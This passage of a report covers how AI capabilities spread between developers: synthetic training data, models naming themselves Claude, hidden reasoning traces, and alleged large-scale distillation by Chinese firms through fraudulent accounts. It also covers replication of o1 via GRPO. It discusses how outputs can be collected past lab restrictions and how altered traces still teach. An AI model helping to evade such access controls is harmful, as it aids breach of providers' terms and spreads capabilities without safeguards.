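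Huang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned that researchers who rely on distillation may stop developing new techniques and that the teacher model's abilities limit the student model's. They also wrote that OpenAI's terms restricted their work to research and that they would not disclose all of it.

Data from public datasets can pass through several developers. OpenThoughts 2, an earlier version of OpenThoughts 3, includes 600,000 examples from a Hugging Face dataset, and the Olmo 3 team then used some of OpenThoughts 2 in mid-training. The table shows some of the other models that contributed to Olmo 3. The fine-tuning figures are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

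| Training stage | Data | Models that wrote it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit | GPT-4o mini | 5.9 billion tokens |
| Mid-training | Rewritten mathematics pages | Qwen3 | 5.6 billion tokens |
| Mid-training | Reasoning traces from other groups' datasets | Gemini, QwQ and others | about 6.5 billion tokens |
| Mid-training | New reasoning traces | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | about 1 billion tokens |
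| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers based on OpenThoughts 3 | QwQ-32B | about 941,000 of 2.27 million examples |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Conversation and safety answers | DeepSeek-R1 | about 180,000 examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 200,000 pairs |

Few developers document their data this thoroughly. When Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had used data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", according to its announcement, which does not name the other models. The section on synthetic data in the company's *Training Data Documentation*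 states only that it generates and uses such data.

The company says this first fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts. But the share of computing does not show how much Kimi's data contributed, because reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, places Inkling at the end of a longer chain, in which capabilities pass from American frontier models to Chinese open-weight models through alleged unauthorized copying, and then to Western companies that lawfully train on the Chinese models. The last step is certain in Inkling's case, but the first rests on accusations. Lambert doubts that developers use open-weight models mainly to launder the outputs of closed ones, because open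 models may be easier to learn from.

### AI-written text on the web

A developer can also train on other models' text by accident, because people publish AI-written articles, reviews and code that later end up in pretraining data. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 1,559 peer reviews that journals had recently published online. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 770 of them. It had flagged none of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, so most of the 770 flags are probably correct. Peer reviews are not typical of text on the web, so the proportion elsewhere may be very different.

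Base models show signs of this contamination before post-training. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* examined which assistant several base models identified as. GPT was the most common answer for all except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Claude's share began to grow with the OLMo models. Developers may also have deliberately trained some base models on synthetic data, so web pages may not explain the whole effect.

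AI-generated text found on the web probably transfers less skill than a curated dataset, because nobody has selected it to teach a particular task and it seldom includes a model's full reasoning. It can still teach a model how AI assistants write and what they call themselves.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Users have reported that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 introduced themselves as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* gives distillation and contaminated training data as possible explanations. The name alone is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because many models sometimes get their own names wrong. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* tested 190 models in eight languages with questions such as "Who are you?" About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. A Claude model answered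 in Chinese that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and a Google model answered in Japanese that it was GPT-4o.

A shared dataset can have the same effect. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes how a model from the Chinese company iFlytek directed a user to an OpenAI developer link. iFlytek blamed a common dataset that contained such links.

A wrong name is better evidence when a model gives it consistently. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 misidentified themselves, they answered "Claude" at least 95% of the time. Lambert attributes such answers to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning traces. But OLMo's instruction-tuned models named ChatGPT just as consistently, and the Olmo 3 team openly documents its use of OpenAI's models. So the name may show that a model was trained on a lot of another model's text, but not who collected that text or whether they had permission.

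A model that never gives the wrong name for itself also proves little about where its training data came from. The Olmo 3 team removed fine-tuning examples that mentioned other developers and included 290 prompts about the model's own identity. Any developer can do the same, whether or not it wants to hide the source of its data.

Writing style is harder to remove from a dataset. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the source without giving them a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, identified the correct lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

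A detector may default to a famous lab when it can't identify a model. Opus 5.5 and Argon had also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but found few of Claude's distinctive traits in them. In texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors found the same dry wit as in Claude's. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. These findings make it more likely that Claude's text influenced the two models, but the influence could still have come through a public dataset or another model.

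A model can also call itself by another model's name even when its writing style identifies its actual developer. Kimi K2.5 often called itself Claude, but Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi's texts to Moonshot.

### Training on a public dataset that began with a closed model

A developer that trains on the reasoning traces the Olmo 3 team obtained from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini is using a secondary training pipeline, even if it has never queried a frontier model itself, because the traces come from OpenAI's models. The traces can also pass on a capability, regardless of who queried the models. In one of the Olmo 3 team's short tests, a set of these traces raised scores on two programming benchmarks by 14 and 20 points over a baseline that already contained strong mathematics and code data.

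OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, but this developer never accepted those terms as a customer and may not know which model generated the data. The labs also can't stop the developer by closing an account.

OpenThoughts 3 is a less clear case of transfer from OpenAI. OpenAI's models helped select the questions, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the answers. A model trained on the dataset therefore learns to solve the questions from QwQ-32B, though it also benefits from how OpenAI's models helped select them.

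A useful test for transfer is whether the student would lose a skill without the data, and whether a model from outside the frontier labs could have written equally good data. Counting any trace of another model's output as transfer would be less useful, because it would include nearly every new model trained on recent web pages. For the mathematics pages, Qwen3 replaced Llama without an obvious loss. When an open-weight model can replace a frontier model in the same way, the frontier model's text may save a developer time or money, but the developer could have acquired the skill without it.

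## Hidden reasoning and outputs collected without permission

Makers of open-weight models usually permit developers to train on the models' outputs. Labs that run closed models hide most of the models' reasoning and forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. In 2026, American labs and the US government alleged that Chinese developers had collected large amounts of this material anyway.

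### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

In one problem from the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the student has to work out how many seats stay empty on an airplane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three quarters of each row. If it trains on the answer alone, it learns to write "24" after this question, which helps little with other questions. A reasoning trace gives the steps: 12 × 8 = 96 seats, ¾ × 8 = 6 usable seats per row, 12 × 6 = 72 usable seats, and 96 − 72 = 24 empty ones. Fine-tuning on the trace adjusts the student at every token, so the student practices each step, and similar steps recur in many other problems.

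Training on traces also changes how the student works on its own. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a student that has learned to answer at once must do the whole calculation before its first token. Learning to write out its steps lets the student spread the calculation over many tokens and reuse the intermediate results. Full traces also show how to check work. In the airplane example, the teacher reached 24 by two routes and then rechecked each multiplication.

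Allouah and colleagues propose a formal measure of how much an example teaches. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, the value of the example is

v(x, y) = −∇L(θ) · ∇ ln q(y | x)

Here θ stands for the student's parameters, L is its loss on the task the developer cares about, and q(y | x) is the probability the student gives to output y for input x. Training on the example moves the parameters in the direction of ∇ ln q. The value v is positive if a small step in that direction lowers the loss and negative if the step raises the loss. A developer can calculate v for every collected trace and weight each trace in training in proportion to exp(ηv). When η is zero, all traces count equally, and a larger η concentrates training on the most useful ones. In the paper's examples, a clear worked solution has a high value and a trace that breaks down into one repeated word has a low one.

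The company that sells the teacher's outputs wants them to be good for customers but to have little value for training a rival. Allouah and colleagues therefore model distillation as a game in which the company chooses how far to alter its outputs and the student chooses which of them to emphasize.

### Why labs show summaries

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Allouah and colleagues cite documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as evidence that frontier labs now hide full reasoning traces or replace them with shorter summaries.

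Google at first showed the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, and some prominent early research on reasoning built on them. It soon began hiding them, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that Google probably feared distillation. Around the release of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces that OpenAI does not show by default.

Hiding the trace makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer, and researchers lose material for their own work. It also gives only partial protection, because a student model can learn from other outputs. Allouah and colleagues list sequences of tool use, corrections of errors and feedback on proposed solutions. A lab that sells a coding agent can hide the trace, but the customer still has to receive the commands the agent runs and the changes it makes to files.

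Followers can also get full reasoning traces from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a lab that hides its traces keeps only its own model's reasoning from them.

### An experiment with a small student

To measure what traces add, Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. One of their tests was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that includes the airplane question.

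Before fine-tuning, the student solved 0.76% of the problems. It solved 3.43% after training on final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning text from commercial frontier models. Gains on MATH, which contains harder competition problems, were small.

Allouah and colleagues describe the commercial models' text as summaries, so the student seems to have learned this much from condensed reasoning. They conclude that nobody should assume summaries remove the risk of distillation. The researchers had no access to the full traces, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the student would have learned from them.

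In their main experiments, the researchers used an open teacher model with 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained the student on its full traces. With this teacher, the same kind of student solved about 57% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than it did with the frontier models' text. On this test, having reasoning steps to train on seems to have mattered much more than which model wrote them. Giving more weight to the most valuable traces made almost no difference with this teacher, but it helped a lot when the researchers had altered the traces to hinder copying.

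Another group had reported that rewriting a teacher's traces cut a Llama-3.2-3B student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The student was training on little more than answers, and its score was close to that of a student trained on answers alone.

These results are good evidence that worked steps teach a small model far more than answers to the same questions do. It is harder to tell how much of the gain was new ability. The untuned student scored only 0.76%, so it may often have failed to attempt a full solution or to give its answer in the expected form. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write out arithmetic that the model could already do.

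The results on harder problems also suggest a limit. The 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 62% of the MATH problems, but the student reached only 15%. The student may have been too small to learn the material, but the training setup could also have contributed. The main experiments allowed at most 2,048 tokens per example, whereas R1 uses several times that on a typical contest problem.

Allouah and colleagues tested one small student model on mathematics, where the reasoning is short and a program can check the answer. Their experiment can't show what a large developer behind the frontier would gain from a frontier lab's reasoning traces. Such a developer already has models that solve grade-school problems almost perfectly, and it can generate its own traces or take them from open models. It would want help with tasks its models still fail, such as long programming jobs.

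### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had used false accounts and businesses that resell access.

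Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported a larger accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter dated June 10 to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude.

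The table lists these claims with the advisory that three US agencies published in September. Anthropic made the first four.

| Date of claim | Developers accused | Claimed volume | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23, 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | not given |
| February 23, 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | not given |
| February 23, 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | not given |
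| June 10, 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges | April 22 to June 5, 2026 |
| September 8, 2026 | All four, StepFun and Z.ai | billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | since at least late 2024 |

The three February figures add up to at least 16.55 million, which is consistent with Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". All of these numbers are rounded minimums, not exact counts. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

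The Alibaba figure works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. The total is larger than the three February figures combined, but the figures don't show whether collection sped up, because Anthropic gave no start or end dates in February. The earlier exchanges could have taken place over a few weeks or more than a year.

Exchanges also vary in length. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same length, Alibaba's exchanges would contain roughly 290 to 720 billion. Those amounts are many times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain less than 4 billion tokens, which Lambert considers barely enough for a substantial experiment, probably by a small team. These estimates don't measure how much of the text the developers kept or trained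 on.

Anthropic also described what each developer sought. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot on those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning, grading answers and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics. According to Anthropic, both DeepSeek and Moonshot sought Claude's reasoning as well as its answers.

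Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from technical data about the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and could compare it with the later release of MiniMax's model. The post gives totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these developers and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

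### Statements by OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic attributed a larger number of exchanges to DeepSeek, but Google's queries and Anthropic's exchanges may not be comparable.

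In an April 23 memo quoted by Lawfare, the White House described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of accounts. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, because labs are getting better at detecting and countering the practice.

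In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting capabilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called the practice the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Counts of tokens and exchanges can't establish this claim, which is stronger than saying that the companies collected outputs.

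SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) details the U.S. agencies' allegations. The agencies said that Moonshot used GPT-4o in training Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 in training Kimi K3. They said that MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and that StepFun drew on Claude and GPT-5 for Step 4. Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to make Qwen better at customer service and carrying out tasks for users. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

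According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies dated Z.ai's collection to the first half of 2026 or earlier. That was early enough for Z.ai to use the tokens in training GLM-5.3, and the model's Claude-like writing style also fits the allegation. But neither the timing nor the style shows that the tokens contributed to GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, for which Z.ai also used reinforcement learning.

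SecureWorld's summary of the case against DeepSeek describes a campaign that supplied training data for V3 and R1, and lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 or Grok 4 existed, so their outputs could have helped only with later versions.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. They did not calculate that cost. At the illustrative prices given earlier, a million exchanges would cost $100,000 to $1.25 million. Adding that amount would raise DeepSeek's figure, but V3 would still not be expensive by American standards.

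It is unclear how far the advisory confirms Anthropic's claims. Some of it describes the same events, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and may rest on what Anthropic told the agencies. Other parts concern different events. The agencies dated Alibaba's collection to late 2025, according to The Next Web, while Anthropic's letter covers six weeks in the spring of 2026. Both may describe one long effort, but the advisory does not corroborate the numbers in Anthropic's letter.

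The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and offered no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns. Their caution is consistent with the Reuters review in AsiaOne, which found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

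### Replies to the accusations

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Alibaba had not immediately responded to Reuters about Anthropic's letter.

The Chinese government gave a fuller answer after the accusation against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (July 27, 2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims lacked evidence, had no legal backing and amounted to a double standard. The spokesperson argued that copying could not explain the Chinese models, because they had come out too soon after American ones and some were too good. The spokesperson added that American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

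The complaint about evidence has some merit. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that AI researchers outside the dispute had also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations. The September advisory later gave more detail about which models Moonshot had allegedly used, but outsiders still cannot check the allegation. Moonshot could also have made technical innovations and still trained on Claude's outputs.

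The argument from timing is weaker because developers can add a rival's outputs during fine-tuning, near the end of training, so they don't need much time to use them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

High quality doesn't rule out distillation either, because a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus well.

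The charge of a double standard is partly right. American developers also train on Chinese models' outputs, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, and Thinking Machines disclosed the training. The American complaint is about outputs collected from closed models against their owners' rules. The frontier labs are in a more awkward position over their own training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations who say the labs trained on copyrighted work illegally.

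Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. The official said the Chinese side was open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitment.

### What "distillation attack" describes

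Anthropic called distillation itself widely used and legitimate in the same post that accused the three developers of attacks. The US agencies also recognized it as a legitimate and useful research method, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

Lambert's reply to Anthropic suggests why the phrase "distillation attack" is still a problem. Most of what people now call distillation is the use of synthetic data, which Lambert considers perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model. Much of it is harmless, such as having a model clean up or reformat existing text. Lambert also says that training on text from any model one doesn't own is arguably distillation, including the Olmo 3 team's use of GPT-4.1. Attaching the word "attack" to this ordinary technique makes it easy to confuse how a developer trained its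 model with how it got the data.

Distilling a model and deceiving a lab to get access are separate matters. If a startup opens an account under its own name, pays for a million answers and trains a competing chatbot on them, it has distilled the model and probably broken its contract, but it has not deceived the lab about who it is. A company in a country where the lab does not sell might use a false account to get help with its bookkeeping, which would evade the lab's access rules without distilling anything. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers of both, but the word "attack" describes the deception better than the training.

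According to SecureWorld, the agencies object to the combination of extraction on an industrial scale, violation of terms and coordinated evasion. Scale alone would be a poor test, since a large business customer or a research group running benchmarks can also send enormous numbers of similar requests. SecureWorld warns that automated systems for detecting distillation could flag legitimate use or miss actual distillation.

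### Breach of terms, illegality and harm

If the facts are as alleged, whether a developer broke a lab's terms is the easiest of these questions to answer. OpenAI's restriction on training competing models has some exceptions. Anthropic bans training competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and its regional restrictions cover Chinese companies and their subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer that used false accounts to train a competing model on Claude's answers would have broken both rules.

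Labs have not enforced such terms consistently. According to Lambert, American academics and developers of open models worried a great deal about them in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024. When Lambert wrote in early 2026, no lab had acted against a smaller developer.

Breaching terms of service is not necessarily a crime. AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal. Fortune (2026) said Anthropic's February post accused the developers of violating corporate law, but the post refers to violations of Anthropic's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

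The way a developer obtained the outputs may create legal liability even where training on them does not. False registration details could support a claim of fraud, and deliberate evasion of technical barriers could support a claim of unauthorized access. American officials in Chengdu said only that some activities could amount to theft. To settle accusations made in a blog post, a letter to senators or an advisory, a court would need evidence about particular accounts and the people who controlled them, and would have to determine which law applied.

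A third question is whether the practice causes harm, and the answer may not depend on the other two. The most direct harm is commercial. A follower that trains on a lab's outputs avoids some research costs, then sells a competing product or gives it away. The lab may lose customers whether or not the follower broke a law. How much Chinese developers have gained from distillation is disputed. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

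Governments are more concerned about military use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems intended to advance China's defense capabilities. Papers and patents show what researchers were trying to build but are weaker evidence of what the armed forces use. For the United States, the concern would remain even if the researchers had taken the outputs from a public dataset and broken no agreement with either lab.

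Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the safeguards that prevent people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If so, the same danger could arise with outputs that a developer had permission to use, because permission doesn't change what a student model learns from them.

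## Published methods and open model reports

A developer can learn from a competitor without using its model's output. Researchers read each other's papers, technical reports and code, exchange news at conferences, and take what they know to new employers. Even when a lab announces a result but keeps the method secret, its competitors learn that the problem can be solved and can commit people and chips to it with less risk of wasting them.

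Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch estimates that it took about half as much computing to train.

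### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning. It published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer, along with a few examples of the model's reasoning traces.

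OpenAI did not publish o1's size or the algorithm, training problems and rewards used to train it. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning traces from users. A few more hints came out in public talks. In an October talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024) described how reinforcement learning had led o1 to break problems into steps and correct its own errors.

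### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek published an algorithm suitable for training a model like o1 seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program or another model can score.

A score alone does not show how much credit an attempt deserves, because a correct answer to an easy question teaches little. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the score the model can expect. GRPO drops the second network. The model instead answers each question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

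Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the other two less likely.

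If only one of the four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a later variant of GRPO that filters out such groups.

GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. It stops rewarding a change once the new model's probability of writing an answer differs from the old model's by more than a set ratio, and it subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence from a reference model.

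DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model answered each question 16 times. Each answer earned a reward if it matched the known answer or, for code, passed the tests, and another if the reasoning was in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had taught it to check its work.

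R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of more readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. DeepSeek reported that training both models cost $294,000, not including the cost of the base model.

### What DeepSeek still had to find out

DeepSeek had already used the GRPO algorithm in its 2024 mathematics work, on a model with 7 billion parameters and with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. For R1-Zero, it used GRPO on a model with 671 billion parameters and allowed 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. The charts in OpenAI's announcement had shown that more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both improved results, which was probably the most valuable thing a competitor could learn from the announcement.

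The announcement was much less help with the details. DeepSeek's early experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME because they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models did improve. DeepSeek also had to find a reward that the model could not easily exploit, and it chose fixed rules over a trained grader for reasoning problems. It tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and hard to check. It also tried a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek published these failures too, which may have saved other developers from repeating them.

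GRPO may not have been essential. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was mainly that it used less memory and needed less tuning.

Moonshot obtained a similar result in the same month by a somewhat different method. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company's model matched o1, with a score of 77.5 on AIME. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, whereas DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero without any worked examples. Both companies succeeded within about four months of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that several recipes could work and that the main uncertainty had been whether the approach was worth the expense. It is also possible that both were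 already close.

In DeepSeek's tests, R1 did about as well as o1 on the AIME problems, solving 79.8% against o1's 79.2%, but did worse on a test of obscure facts, answering 30.1% of the questions correctly against o1's 47.0%.

Distillation from OpenAI's models is a competing explanation for R1's success. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this, but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek said it trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such text on purpose.

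DeepSeek tested whether its reinforcement learning method works without o1's reasoning by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without any text from o1. But the model still scored far below R1, so the experiment can't rule out that OpenAI's text in the training data of R1's base model contributed to R1's higher score.

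### Whether replication can make up for less computing

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power can compete at the frontier by replicating its innovations. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's spending grew to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

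A smaller developer can catch up by copying a new method only if the method helps it more than it helps the larger developer. If the method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a developer with ten times the computing power keeps its tenfold advantage.

Epoch accepts that replication can be fast and need relatively little computing. It estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But it doubts that this is enough for other developers to keep up with the leader. A developer that understands a new method immediately may still need about three months for a training run, during which the leader continues to advance. Developers also need experiments to find out what works, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation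 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) similarly argues that researchers need computing to develop and validate new algorithms.

Epoch's other main reason is that knowledge also flows to frontier labs, which read the same literature and can hire people from smaller developers. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Epoch concludes that replication probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but describes its evidence as limited.

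The point about training time applies least to post-training methods like R1's. DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. A follower that already has a strong base model can adopt a post-training method much faster than one that must pretrain a new model, though the experiments beforehand take more time.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI's spending on experiments shows that copying does not eliminate research costs, but it doesn't show how much copying saved them. Even when methods spread in both directions, developers may not benefit equally, because a developer that is behind has more to learn from the leader than the reverse, unless the leader can keep its best methods secret.

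A rough calculation supports Epoch's conclusion that shared methods alone are not enough. The computing power required for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fixed budget would need about two years to reach the leader's present level, even if it got every new method immediately. Followers have recently caught up much faster. Their budgets have grown, the gap in individual training runs may be smaller than the gap in total spending, and some have trained on the leaders' outputs.

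Competing at the frontier is also harder than following it at a steady distance. By Epoch's own measurements, open models have stayed a roughly constant interval behind. That is enough for capabilities to keep reaching models with weaker safeguards, even if no follower ever takes the lead.

### Methods that followers publish

GRPO itself spread from a follower. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" in the field. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The training compared the model's repairs with programmers' repairs. The model fixed 41.0% of the problems in a standard test, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model.

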